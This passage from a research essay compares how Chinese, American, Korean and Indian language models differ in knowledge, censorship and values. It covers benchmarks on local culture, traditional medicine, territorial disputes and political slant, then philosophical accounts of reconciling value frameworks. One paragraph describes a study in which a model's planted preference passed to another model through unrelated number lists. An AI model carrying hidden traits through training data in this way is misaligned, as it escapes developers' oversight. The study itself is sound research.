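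Marco-MoE is better documented because its developers published their data and methods. Jiang and colleagues started from a small Qwen model and trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens. About 73 percent of the 2.4 trillion tokens in the first stage came from Nemotron, a group of datasets from the American company NVIDIA, or from translations of those datasets. The team also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to break broad cultural themes into detailed topics and based the questions about regional culture on them, so an American model influenced what a Chinese company's model was taught about the world's cultures. In post-training, the developers also used a form of distillation from more capable models.

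American data, and some choices made by an American model, went into a Chinese model. The team tested knowledge, reasoning and translation, so the results don't show whether American values went in too. Many of the NVIDIA datasets consist of mathematics, code, science, and questions about the facts in a text.

Experimental evidence suggests that preferences can pass from one model to another through unrelated data. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the same model on the lists, it named owls as its favourite animal far more often, although the lists didn't mention animals. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models. As far as anyone knows, GPT and Qwen don't share a base model, so this kind of transfer probably doesn't explain why Chinese models lean toward American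 answers.

Ordinary imitation does not require such a match. If a developer trains a model on thousands of replies in which another assistant tells adult children to put their own careers first, the model will probably learn to give the same advice, whoever built the assistant. Copying could plausibly explain DeepSeek's lean, but so could English web text and similar post-training, and American models lean about as strongly without learning from a foreign model. The accusation against DeepSeek, true or not, therefore does little to explain its answers on divorce or obedience.

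## What the models know and say about local life, medicine, history and territory

A model can give a bad answer to a factual question about China or India for different reasons. It may never have learned the fact. It may have learned a different standard for what counts as a fact; a practitioner of Chinese medicine and a cardiologist, for example, would explain a weak pulse differently. Or its developer may have trained it to avoid the subject. The bad answer can look the same in each case, but the remedy differs. Training on more Hindi text can supply a missing fact about Bihar, but it won't get a model to discuss a subject it was trained to avoid.

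### The same facts in seven languages

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, tested eight models on wars, national leaders, national parks and UNESCO heritage sites in nine countries, including China, India and Japan. The models had to choose the year in which a war began or a leader was born, or the region where a site lies, from four options. Every question came in seven languages, among them Hindi, Japanese and Chinese but not Korean. These are GPT-4's scores, averaged over the nine countries:

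| Topic | English | Hindi | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National parks | 97% | 83% | 75% | 60% |
| Heritage sites | 96% | 88% | 92% | 81% |
| Wars | 74% | 58% | 60% | 59% |
| Leaders | 62% | 47% | 48% | 48% |

The 60 percent score for questions asked in Chinese includes parks in Spain and Mexico, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 knew little about China. Averaged over the seven languages, GPT-4 placed 88 percent of Japanese parks correctly, 87 percent of Indian ones and 86 percent of Chinese ones, compared with 67 percent of German ones. It had evidently learned a good deal about Asia but used that knowledge most reliably in English. Tanwar and colleagues often found that a model showed more knowledge of a country when asked in English than in the country's own main language.

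To measure how much knowledge carries over between languages, they divide the number of items a model gets right in every language by the number it gets right in at least one:

$$\mathrm{TC}=\frac{\left|\bigcap_{l} C_l\right|}{\left|\bigcup_{l} C_l\right|}$$

Here C_l is the set of items the model gets right in language l. If the model can place 100 parks in at least one language but only 44 of them in all seven, its total coverage is 44 percent, which was GPT-4's score for parks. Across English, German, Spanish and Russian alone, GPT-4 scored 86 percent. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because a lucky guess in one language adds to the denominator but rarely to the numerator.

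Qwen3, a Chinese model, also did better in Western languages, but this result is unreliable. The 14-billion-parameter version got only 12 percent of the leaders' birth years right in Chinese and 4 percent in Japanese, while random guessing should get about 25 percent. Most of these failures probably come from how Qwen3 wrote its answers or how the scoring program read them. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 12 percent on the same questions in English, where lack of knowledge is an even less likely explanation.

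The questions also slightly favour English. The researchers took their lists from English Wikipedia and had GPT-4 translate the names, so a Chinese park may appear under a name that few Chinese people use. Some dates differ between English and Chinese sources. English-language histories usually date the Second Sino-Japanese War from 1937, but Chinese textbooks since 2017 have dated it from 1931. When the answer is a year, the wrong options are five to ten years away from it, so a question about this war could include China's official date as a wrong option.

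### Local names in local sentences

A model can know where a park is and still use the wrong names and dishes when it writes about Korean life. In *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in nine Asian languages. They collected 19,530 names of people, places, foods, drinks, authors and sports clubs, and 2,173 sentences with a gap, based on social media posts. Some gaps fit only a local name, such as one for a drink that the writer says they absolutely have to have when they go to Korea.

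For each such sentence, the researchers compared the probability a model gives every local name with the probability it gives every Western one. With N local names a and M Western names b, the bias score for a sentence c is

$$\mathrm{CBS}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[P(b_j\mid c)>P(a_i\mid c)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the Western name is more probable and 0 otherwise. Two Korean drinks and two Western ones make four pairs, so if the Western drink is more probable in one pair, the score is 25 percent. Naous and colleagues expected scores of 5 percent or less. Most were 30 to 40 percent, but they ranged from about 5 percent for Chinese food to nearly 75 percent for Japanese authors. Scores were only slightly higher for neutral sentences, such as one about what the writer will eat today, so mentioning Korea or India made little difference.

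The test is a bit harsh because it compares obscure local items with famous Western ones. A model might reasonably rate a well-known foreign author above a Japanese novelist whom few Japanese people read. Even so, the four models tested differed by language. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was the best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while Meta's Llama 3.3 beat it in Hindi. Naous and colleagues link this to the tokenizers. Qwen's vocabulary covers the East Asian scripts better and Llama's the Hindi script, which probably reflects how much text in each language the developers used.

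Tokenization could explain part of the pattern, though. The researchers score a name by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a name split into many tokens tends to score low. If Qwen's tokenizer splits Korean names into fewer tokens, they will score higher even if the model has learned no more about Korea.

Models that too often prefer Western names when filling a gap can still be better at recognizing local names when reading. In a reading test, the models had to pick out a name from a paragraph, and the researchers put local and Western names into the same paragraphs. In Korean, all four models were more accurate with Korean names, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The advantage for local names was 8 to 19 points in Japanese and 4 to 12 in Hindi, while in Chinese the difference stayed under 3 points in either direction.

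The researchers also swapped names in sentences whose tone people had already judged, and asked the models whether each sentence was positive or negative, which shouldn't depend on the name. Llama and Google's Gemma more often misread sentences with Western names as negative, while Qwen more often misread sentences with Asian names as positive, especially in Indian languages. These associations are small, but they could add up to a difference in outlook, and they vary by developer.

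*CLIcK* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) tests Korean knowledge in more depth, with 1,995 questions from Korean exams and textbooks on the country's language, history, law, traditions and popular culture. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 got only about half of the culture questions right, and the open Korean models of the time did worse. Those Korean models were small, so their lower scores probably reflect their size more than their training on Korean text. Local adaptation didn't reliably help Indian models on tests of Indian customs either.

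### Examinations in traditional Chinese medicine

In all these tests, people in different countries would mostly agree on the right answer. Medicine is different because China, India and South Korea license practitioners of traditional systems alongside doctors trained in biomedicine. Traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) explains illness through qi, yin and yang, and imbalances among organ systems that don't correspond exactly to the organs of anatomy. A practitioner identifies a pattern, such as a deficiency of spleen qi, and chooses herbs or acupuncture points to match. A student's answer to a question about these patterns and treatments is right or wrong only by the standards of the tradition.

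The best-known comparison is a short letter by Zhu, Mou and colleagues (2024), *Language and cultural bias in AI*. On 2 January 2024 they gave eight models 140 questions on basic theory, diagnosis, herbs and formulas from China's 2022 licensing examination for practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine. Each model answered every question three times in Chinese, and the researchers counted a question as correct if at least two answers were right. The four Chinese models averaged 78.4 percent and the four Western ones 35.9 percent. All the Chinese models, including Baidu's Ernie Bot-4 with 78.6 percent, passed the 60 percent mark, while all the Western ones, including GPT-4, failed.

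This result is now mostly of historical interest. In a later evaluation, *Are AI tutors ready for the TCM classroom?*, every model scored above 70 percent in core subjects such as basic theory and diagnosis. GPT-5.1-Chat scored lower in specialized fields, at about 66 percent in both gynaecology and surgery. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 97 percent in basic theory. The questions differ from those in the 2024 letter, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but leading Western models have clearly improved a good deal at TCM since then.

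The gap is still very large among small models that people can run on their own computers. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 of them on 38,279 five-option questions from licensing material for traditional Chinese medicine. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 39.6 percent, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 scored 60.8 percent. None of the American OLMo models reached 27 percent, and guessing would give about 20 percent on questions with one right answer.

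Huang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of Chinese text in pretraining. This is the obvious explanation, and the size of the gap supports it. But all the successful models come from Alibaba, so the test can't separate the effect of Chinese text in general from the effect of other things Alibaba did, such as training on exam questions. Some of the questions come from the open web, where any developer could have collected them with their answers. The researchers also used a Qwen model to extract the questions from PDF files, which may have favoured material that Qwen processes well.

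To compare the models with people, they had 101 licensed practitioners answer part of the test. For the 4,801 questions that received three independent answers, the majority answer was right 64.9 percent of the time. Nine Qwen models did better, the best scoring 86.7 percent. The practitioners spent a median of 23.5 seconds per question, so they could probably do better.

On the 616 questions that all three practitioners missed, the best model scored 87.3 percent, slightly above its average. If the models worked through problems as practitioners do, they should struggle with many of the same questions. The models' lead over the practitioners was greatest on regulations, which mainly require remembering rules, and smallest on diagnosis. This looks more like recall of textbooks than clinical judgement, although practitioners may also miss questions because they have forgotten what they once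 memorized.

### Knowing a tradition and endorsing it

A high score on a TCM exam shows that a model can give the answers the tradition expects, but not that it would use them to treat a patient. This is especially clear in the test by Zhu and colleagues, who began each question with "In traditional Chinese medicine theory" so that the models would recognize the subject. The phrase also indicated which standard to apply, so a model could answer correctly without accepting any claim about qi.

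*Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine* makes the related objection that licensing examinations are meant to select people who are fit to practise, whereas a system that has to understand and reason about TCM needs other abilities. Examiners can assume that a human candidate who knows the theory has also seen patients, but they can't assume this of a language model.

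A test of whether a model endorses a medical tradition would not name the tradition. A user could write in Chinese that she has felt cold and tired for weeks and ask what to do. One model might suggest a blood test for anaemia and thyroid disease, another warming foods and a herbal formula, and a third both, with an explanation of how good the evidence is for each. If the user then asked why a herb works, a model could cite a classical text, long clinical use or a randomized trial. The kind of justification a model gives would reveal more about its framework than correct exam answers do.

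Qwen does far better on Chinese medicine than Western models of its size, yet Chinese models lean towards American answers on value surveys. Training on Chinese text seems to have given Qwen detailed knowledge of a Chinese tradition without making its survey answers much more Chinese.

### Ayurveda

India offers a useful comparison because its own models are so much smaller. Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine, explains health as a balance of three doshas, or bodily principles. Devane, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaBench V1*, collected 74,166 questions from Indian examinations in agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, and 14,963 of them are on Ayurveda. These are some of the results on that part:

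| Model | Origin | English questions | Hindi questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 62.8% | 54.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 60.3% | 54.8% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 51.4% | 37.0% | 46.0% |
| Param-1 | India | 41.1% | 38.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 40.6% | 31.9% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | United States | 35.3% | 29.7% | 33.2% |
| Sarvam-1 | India | 29.7% | 28.4% | 29.2% |

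The large American and Chinese models answer Ayurveda questions better than the Indian models do. But Param-1, from the BharatGen consortium, beats other models of its size, most clearly on the Hindi questions. On agriculture it scored only 32.2 percent against 42.5 for Qwen2.5-3B, so general ability alone doesn't explain its lead in Ayurveda. Indian training text probably gave it an advantage in a subject that foreign developers have little reason to cover. BharatGen also built the test, so an outside check would be useful. Sarvam-1, another small Indian model, shows no such advantage and scored only a little above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

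BharatGen has also built a specialist Ayurveda model. *AyurParam (2025)* reports that it scored 40.1 percent on the multiple-choice questions, which make up most of the Ayurveda test. The general Param-1 model scored 40.0 percent on the whole test, so the extra Ayurvedic training seems to have added little that the test measures.

Most models did worse in Hindi, but the Hindi questions aren't translations of the English ones, and they may be harder. The Ayurveda questions include 9,348 in English and 5,615 in Hindi, because much of India's professional education takes place in English. A model can therefore learn a lot about an Indian tradition from English text. This makes Ayurveda a weaker test of language than Chinese medicine, and it may partly explain why GPT-4o does so well.

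### Who owns the islands

Claimants in a territorial dispute disagree about who owns the territory, and they often write about it in different languages. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) asked models which country each of 251 disputed territories taken from Wikipedia belongs to, once in English and once in each claimant's main language. This produced 726 questions in 49 languages, and the models had to choose one country for each.

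For the 161 territories with a single controlling country, they measured how far the language of the question sways the answer:

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{Con}-\mathrm{Non}}{\mathrm{Non}}$$

Con is how often a model names the controlling country when the question is in that country's language, and Non is how often it does so when the question is in the other claimants' languages. GPT-4's Con was 76.9 percent and its Non was 63.2 percent. Dividing the 13.7-point difference by 63.2 gives a bias of about 22 percent. A model that gave the same answers in every language would score 0.

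Some older open models were much more biased. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, had a bias of 94 percent, while a version with additional training on instructions had 37 percent. This is some evidence that the bias starts in the pretraining text, where Spanish pages call Ceuta Spanish and Arabic pages call it Moroccan, and that post-training can reduce it. However, the later version was also slightly less likely to name the controller in the controller's own language.

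When Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, its bias fell to 10 percent. When they prompted it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language they were using, its bias rose to 34 percent. The peacekeeper role removed the disagreement between languages over Crimea. GPT-4 assigned it to Ukraine in both Russian and Ukrainian, though without the role it had chosen Russia when prompted in Russian. But for Taiwan the role created a disagreement. Without it, GPT-4 chose the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) in both simplified and traditional characters. With it, GPT-4 chose the People's Republic in simplified characters, which the mainland uses. The role also produced different answers in Hebrew and Arabic about the Golan Heights, where the two had previously matched.

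These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may answer more consistently. The forced choice also exaggerates the problem, because an ordinary user would usually get a paragraph that mentions both claims. Even when forced to choose on Crimea and Taiwan, GPT-4 added a note about the other side.

Several territorial disputes matter especially to speakers of Korean, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. South Korea controls the islets of Dokdo, which Japan claims as Takeshima. Japan controls the Senkaku Islands, which China claims as Diaoyu. India, Pakistan and China each hold part of Kashmir, and India governs Arunachal Pradesh, most of which China claims as southern Tibet. The dataset includes Jammu and Kashmir, but Li and colleagues individually discuss only Crimea, Taiwan and the Golan Heights. An average over 161 territories is weak evidence of how a model answers questions about Dokdo.

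The names of disputed territories make it difficult to test models fairly. A Korean who asks about the islets will call them Dokdo and a Japanese person will call them Takeshima, so the wording of each question already suggests an answer. A researcher could use the neutral name, Liancourt Rocks, in both languages, but almost nobody asks that way. The islands called Senkaku in Japanese and Diaoyu in Chinese present the same problem. A sensible test would use both national and neutral names and put the questions to Korean, Japanese, Chinese and American models, so that the effects of wording, language and model origin could be measured separately.

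Some evidence comes from spot checks of a single Chinese product, DeepSeek. In February 2025 South Korea's National Intelligence Service said that DeepSeek called kimchi a Korean dish when asked in Korean, but said it came from China when asked in Chinese. Indian newspapers reported around the same time that DeepSeek's chatbot declined to discuss Arunachal Pradesh and suggested another topic. The kimchi answers could easily come from Korean and Chinese web pages that disagree. The reply about Arunachal Pradesh is harder to explain that way, because there is plenty of text about it in English, Hindi and Chinese.

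### China's content rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law, as the Party understands them. They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image or promotes separatism. They also ban content that many other countries restrict, such as incitement to ethnic hatred. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the model from generating it, fix the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities.

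The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and laboratories that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A Korean developer who downloads Qwen is therefore outside the rules, but the model may still reflect training that Alibaba did with those rules in mind.

In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a technical document on how companies should test their models. It calls for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects. To comply, a company has to get its model to give acceptable answers about modern Chinese history rather than refuse all political questions,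 so it has a reason to shape what the model says as well as what it avoids.

### Refusals, omissions and favourable descriptions

Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed paper *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026) tested Chinese and American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese and English. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot refused about a third of the questions, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and more often inaccurate.

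When a model gets a fact wrong, it can be hard to tell whether it never learned the fact or was trained to avoid it. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, as a Japanese scientist. Its developer might have trained it to avoid him. But censors had also removed most mentions of Liu from the Chinese web, so the model may have learned almost nothing about him and made something up, as models do with obscure people.

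Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but a slant in its descriptions is harder to notice. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested for this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, first published in 2024. They asked models from several regions to describe roughly 4,000 political figures from recent history, then had each model rate how positively its own description portrayed the person. This method avoids direct questions about a model's views, which a chatbot may answer guardedly.

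The ratings varied with the model's region and, within the same model, with the language of the prompt. Western models tended to rate people associated with liberal democracy and human rights more favourably, while Chinese models, and models prompted in Chinese, tended to favour people in line with China's government. Ratings also differed among models from the same country. American models differed on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home. Companies evidently have some influence over these ratings, even when they work with the same country's text and laws.

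Having a model grade its own description saves a lot of work but makes the results somewhat less certain, because two models may use the scale differently. Political judgements about dissidents or party leaders are also only one part of an outlook.

### Text, post-training or a filter

A Chinese chatbot's answer may reflect the text it learned from, the answers its developer rewarded, or a separate filter that checks what it writes. The filter is the easiest to identify. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's website saw it begin an answer about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, then saw a refusal replace the text. People who downloaded the model and ran it themselves didn't have that filter and often got more information, but they still got refusals and official phrases, which must have come from the model itself.

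Post-training accounts for at least part of what remains. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further on questions and answers about some 300 topics censored in China. In Perplexity's own tests, the new version answered such questions about as readily as Western models did. DeepSeek's original model had probably already learned the facts about Tiananmen, which the English web covers at length, but some of the other facts may have come from Perplexity's training examples.

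Pan and Xu's results also suggest that censored Chinese text is not the whole explanation. The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones even in English, where censored Chinese text should have made little difference because both had access to much the same English web.

Training text has an effect of its own, however. In *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared a large open collection of training text with news articles that China's propaganda authorities had scripted or coordinated. They found matching passages in between 1 and 2 percent of the collection's Chinese documents, far more documents than came from Chinese Wikipedia. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from this material, which suggests that they were trained on it too.

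The researchers then trained an open model further on state media, after which it gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions. Only the added text changed in this experiment, so the shift can be attributed to that text. They also found that commercial models answer more favourably about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English. American companies have no duty to uphold socialist values, so when their models show this difference, the likely cause is the training text. A government that fills its country's web with its own material can affect foreign models without regulating them, because developers everywhere need Chinese text.

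The same mechanism should apply to any country whose media repeat one position. Waight and colleagues compared many countries and found that models tend to describe a government more favourably in its country's language where the press is less free. The mechanism does not require censorship, so it also fits the answers about territory. Nearly all Korean text treats Dokdo as Korean because nearly all Koreans believe it is.

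### Limits outside China

Western, Korean and Indian developers also limit their models' answers, though on different subjects and mostly by their own choice. Before India's 2024 election, Google restricted its Gemini chatbot's answers about elections. American models also refused some survey questions on abortion, and Llama 3.1's near-certain answer that military rule is very bad may also be a product of post-training. Many people will find these limits more acceptable than silence about Tiananmen, but both make it harder for researchers to tell what a model learned from its training text.

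Governments elsewhere also put pressure on AI companies. In February 2024 Gemini answered a question about whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, is a fascist, and a minister said the answer broke Indian law. The government then told companies to get permission before offering unreliable models to the public, but withdrew that demand two weeks later. Indian law also makes it an offence to publish a map of India that differs from the official one, which shows all of Kashmir and Arunachal Pradesh as Indian. A company that offers a chatbot with maps in India therefore has a legal reason to take India's side in these territorial disputes. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which could influence how companies train the models they also sell to other customers.

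South Korea's National Security Act punishes praise of North Korea, so Naver would have good reason to be careful on that subject. But its HyperCLOVA X model was also neutral on ordinary domestic issues that no law covers.

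## Whether different value frameworks can be reconciled in principle

Reconciling the values of a Chinese and an American model could mean any of four things, which are easy to confuse. Each side might learn to state the other's view accurately. Both might accept the same conduct for different reasons. Both might accept a fair procedure for deciding what to do, even when the result goes against them. Or both might come to hold the same values.

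Suppose a daughter tells an assistant that her father has terminal cancer and doesn't know it, and asks whether to tell him. One answer starts from the patient's right to know. He may want to settle his affairs or refuse more chemotherapy, and nobody else should make those choices for him. The other answer starts from the family's duty to shield him. The news could destroy his hope, and his children can carry the knowledge and make the decisions for him. (Both answers are invented. The value surveys that researchers give to models don't ask this question, so Chinese and American models may not divide over it at all.)

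### The case under each meaning

An assistant that favours telling can state the other view accurately only if it describes the shielding in words that the relatives who do it would accept. They would not accept "They are in denial", but "They are taking the fear on themselves so that he can enjoy his last months" comes closer. Davidson's argument against untranslatable conceptual schemes suggests that such a description is always at least partly possible, and large models can probably produce one already. The description helps the daughter understand her relatives better, but she still doesn't know what to do.

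Both assistants might agree to advise her to find out, without naming the disease, how much her father wants to hear. One would approve because this leaves him in control, the other because it spares him details he dreads. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 41 relatives of Chinese cancer patients, describes a real case in which a relative asked her mother, hypothetically, whether she could accept it if life might not be long. The mother joked that otherwise there would be no room on earth, and the relative then told her the diagnosis step by step. The assistants would disagree if a father asked for the whole truth and his family believed it would crush him.

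As a fair procedure, a hospital could ask every adult on admission who should hear serious news first, and then follow the answer. South Korea has used a similar procedure for a different decision since 2018, letting adults register in advance whether they want treatment that only prolongs dying. Relatives might accept a result they dislike if the rule was in place before anyone fell ill. But this rule gives the father the final say, so a family that thinks such decisions belong to the family gives up part of its view by agreeing to it.

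If both sides came to hold the same values, they would weigh honesty against protection in the same way. The daughter doesn't need such agreement to act, but it does sometimes happen, as with American doctors.

### Opinion is divided, and it has changed

*The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* reports that in a 1961 survey of 219 doctors in Chicago, 90 percent said they generally did not tell cancer patients their diagnosis. American practice reversed in the following decades, so the right to know is fairly recent in Western medicine. The bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie argues that China once had a long tradition of telling patients directly, which people have since forgotten. If he is right, Chinese and Western medicine have each favored both answers to the daughter at different times.

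Most patients in Asia want to be told about their illness. Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues (2019), in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, separately questioned 250 patients and 250 family caregivers at an Indian cancer hospital. Among patients, 81.2 percent wanted to know the full name of their illness, but only 34.0 percent of caregivers wanted the patient to know it. For expected survival, the topic closest to the daughter's question, the figures were 72.8 and 8.8 percent. Some families refused to let the patient take part, so the study probably missed many patients who knew least. Hu and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of Chinese studies with a similar result, in which about 90 percent of patients wanted to know their diagnosis and about half of relatives chose to hide it.

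The same person can also hold both views. Li, Walker and Nie (2025), in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities*, interviewed 36 patients, relatives and health workers in Tianjin and Beijing. When they thought as caregivers, most considered family control better for patients. When they imagined being the patient, most wanted the information and a chance to decide. The sample is small, but the results suggest that much of the apparent conflict between cultures is between patients and the people caring for them.

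*Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors* (Xu and Yuan, 2024) reports a survey of 368 doctors aged 35 or under. Of these, 73.4 percent said they would hide an adult patient's condition if the family said this was in the patient's best interest, and 19.8 percent would refuse. For elderly patients who could still make their own decisions, 79.6 percent would hide it. These doctors trained after informed consent had entered Chinese law and medical textbooks, so the new rules have evidently changed practice less than one might expect. Xu and Yuan found no explicit legal provision that allows a doctor to conceal a condition because the family asks.

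*Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues, 2004) reports that, among surveyed Tokyo voters who wanted full and immediate disclosure, 66.1 percent said they would still go along with their family's decision. So a person can want the truth and still trust the family to overrule that wish. *Discordance between Perceived and Actual Cancer Stage among Cancer Patients in Korea* reports that half of patients with advanced cancer in South Korea believed their disease was at an earlier stage than it was. Silent doctors, protective relatives or the patients' own hopes could explain this, and the finding doesn't show what the patients would have preferred.

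### MacIntyre on Confucians and Aristotelians

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who defended a modern version of Aristotle's ethics, doubted that there is any neutral way to judge between such views. In a 1991 essay on the conversation between Confucians and Aristotelians, he granted that they agree about some virtues but argued that their traditions are incommensurable. *How can traditions be commensurable* (2018) explains that this term, which comes largely from Thomas Kuhn, means having no common measure. The Confucian account of good conduct depends on *li*, or ritual propriety, while Aristotle's depends on the *polis*, a self-governing city of citizens, and neither idea has a real place in the other account. If a Confucian and an Aristotelian both judged the daughter, each could give reasons, but they would have no shared standard for deciding whose reasons were better.

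This claim is weaker than radical incommensurability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* describes as the view that one tradition's questions and answers can't even be meaningfully stated in the other. MacIntyre thought that a person could learn a rival tradition from the inside, like a second first language, and then examine the home tradition from the rival's standpoint, looking for problems that its adherents recognize but cannot solve. If the rival tradition can solve those problems and explain why they arose, the adherents have good reason to concede defeat. One side can therefore win the argument without any neutral standard, though nothing guarantees that either will.

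Something like the start of this process is visible in the Chinese debate about concealing cancer diagnoses. Hu and colleagues write that concealment fits the Confucian value of *he* (harmony) but conflicts with the equally Confucian values of *yi* (righteousness) and *xin* (trustworthiness). A Confucian can therefore object to concealment on Confucian grounds. Anyone who thinks that respecting people means informing them also has to explain what to do about the Tokyo respondents who would rather know but would let their families decide.

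Critics reply that the traditions share more than MacIntyre allows. May Sim, a scholar of both Aristotle and Confucius, looks for a common basis in Aristotle's categories, such as quality and relation, in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle* (2009). MacIntyre could answer that this judges Confucius by Aristotle's standards. The case of concealed diagnoses suggests a more damaging objection to MacIntyre. Families who conceal a diagnosis usually say that the truth would harm the patient, and their opponents care about harm too. According to a review of 23 studies that Hu and colleagues cite, patients who knew their diagnosis did not have a worse quality of life overall. A family that conceals only to prevent harm should give that finding some weight, whatever its philosophy. People may still disagree about what counts as harm (dying unprepared might be one), but they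 would still have a good deal in common.

### Taylor on norms and the reasons for them

Two traditions that share only some standards might still agree on rules. The philosopher Charles Taylor proposed this in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (Taylor, 1996). He imagined peoples who agree on norms of conduct, disagree about why the norms are right, and are content to live with that disagreement.

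Taylor separated the legal form of Western human rights from the philosophy associated with them, although critics tend to attack both together. In the legal form, a man's right to life means not only that it is wrong to kill him but also that he has a role in enforcing the protection and, in principle, the power to waive it. The philosophy puts the individual first and gives great weight to individual consent. Lee Kuan Yew, who had led Singapore for three decades, objected to both because he thought they eroded community. Taylor thought that a society could adopt either without the other, although he suspected that a real consensus would require changes to both.

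It matters a lot that the father can waive a right. If doctors simply had a duty to inform him, they would have to tell him even if he begged them not to. A right to know is something he can pass to his daughter, as many of the Tokyo respondents apparently would. A family that values loyalty above independence could accept such a right, since it lets a father show trust in his children. The right to know, though supposedly individualistic, would therefore allow the family a larger role than a flat duty of honesty would.

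The main difficulty is that people's reasons for accepting a rule determine how far they extend it. Suppose everyone agrees to "tell the patient gently", some out of respect for his choices and others because they think honest families are happier. When telling him would clearly make him miserable, the first group will still want to tell him and the second won't. The agreement covers easy cases but fails in the hard ones, where somebody would ask an assistant for advice. Taylor could answer that people still gain a lot by agreeing on the easy cases. That seems right for human rights such as freedom from torture, but such agreement is less useful to a family facing a hard case at a hospital.

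### Gabriel's fair principles for AI

Taylor's consensus resembles the "overlapping consensus" of the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked how citizens with incompatible religions and moralities could live under one constitution. Rawls answered that they could endorse the same political principles for different reasons. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020).

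Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles for AI in particular that people could accept if they regarded one another as free and equal, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it in. Even if someone found that theory, reasonable people would still disagree about it, and a powerful technology that followed it would impose it on them. He also sees problems with relying only on each country's own principles of justice, because a local majority may support oppression, decent societies with different principles still come into conflict, and AI may be hard to divide up by country.

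He therefore considers human rights, which people defend on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian grounds. Negative rights, which forbid certain harms, have wide support but give little guidance. Support is weaker for positive rights, which entitle people to goods and services and give more guidance. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) also argues that human rights are the best candidate for an international consensus, because general human values differ so much between and within countries. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) suggests that these rights could serve as a baseline to which communities add their own values.

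In the father's case, a negative rule might forbid lying to him, while a positive one would require someone to inform him. Even the negative rule is too strong for many families. Relatives told Hu and colleagues that they had called a tumour "just a lump" and described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover.

Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. He discusses an analysis of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed deeply over what the principles mean and how to apply them. The shared words may hide disagreement, just as both answers to the daughter could easily be described as respecting her father. Most of the documents also came from richer countries, and companies wrote the largest share.

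Another of his proposals uses Rawls's veil of ignorance. People choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society, so nobody can favour their own side. Here, a person wouldn't know whether they would be the father or the daughter. The interviews in Tianjin and Beijing come close to this, and they suggest that people would want at least a rule that someone asks the patient. The interviews are only a rough guide, because the participants imagined one role after the other, while someone behind the veil would have to weigh both at once.

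The most serious objection to this approach is that it starts from a liberal assumption, that people are free and equal individuals who can be separated, at least in thought, from their beliefs and relationships. Someone who thinks that being a daughter is part of who she is may reply that a chooser without a father can't know what daughters owe. The American philosopher Michael Sandel made much the same objection in 1982, so it isn't specifically Asian. Rawls answered that the assumption is political and concerns only shared rules, so people can keep their own views about what a person is. This answer works fairly well for constitutions but less well here, because much of the disagreement is about whether the father counts as a separate individual or as a member of his family.

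### Harmony without agreement

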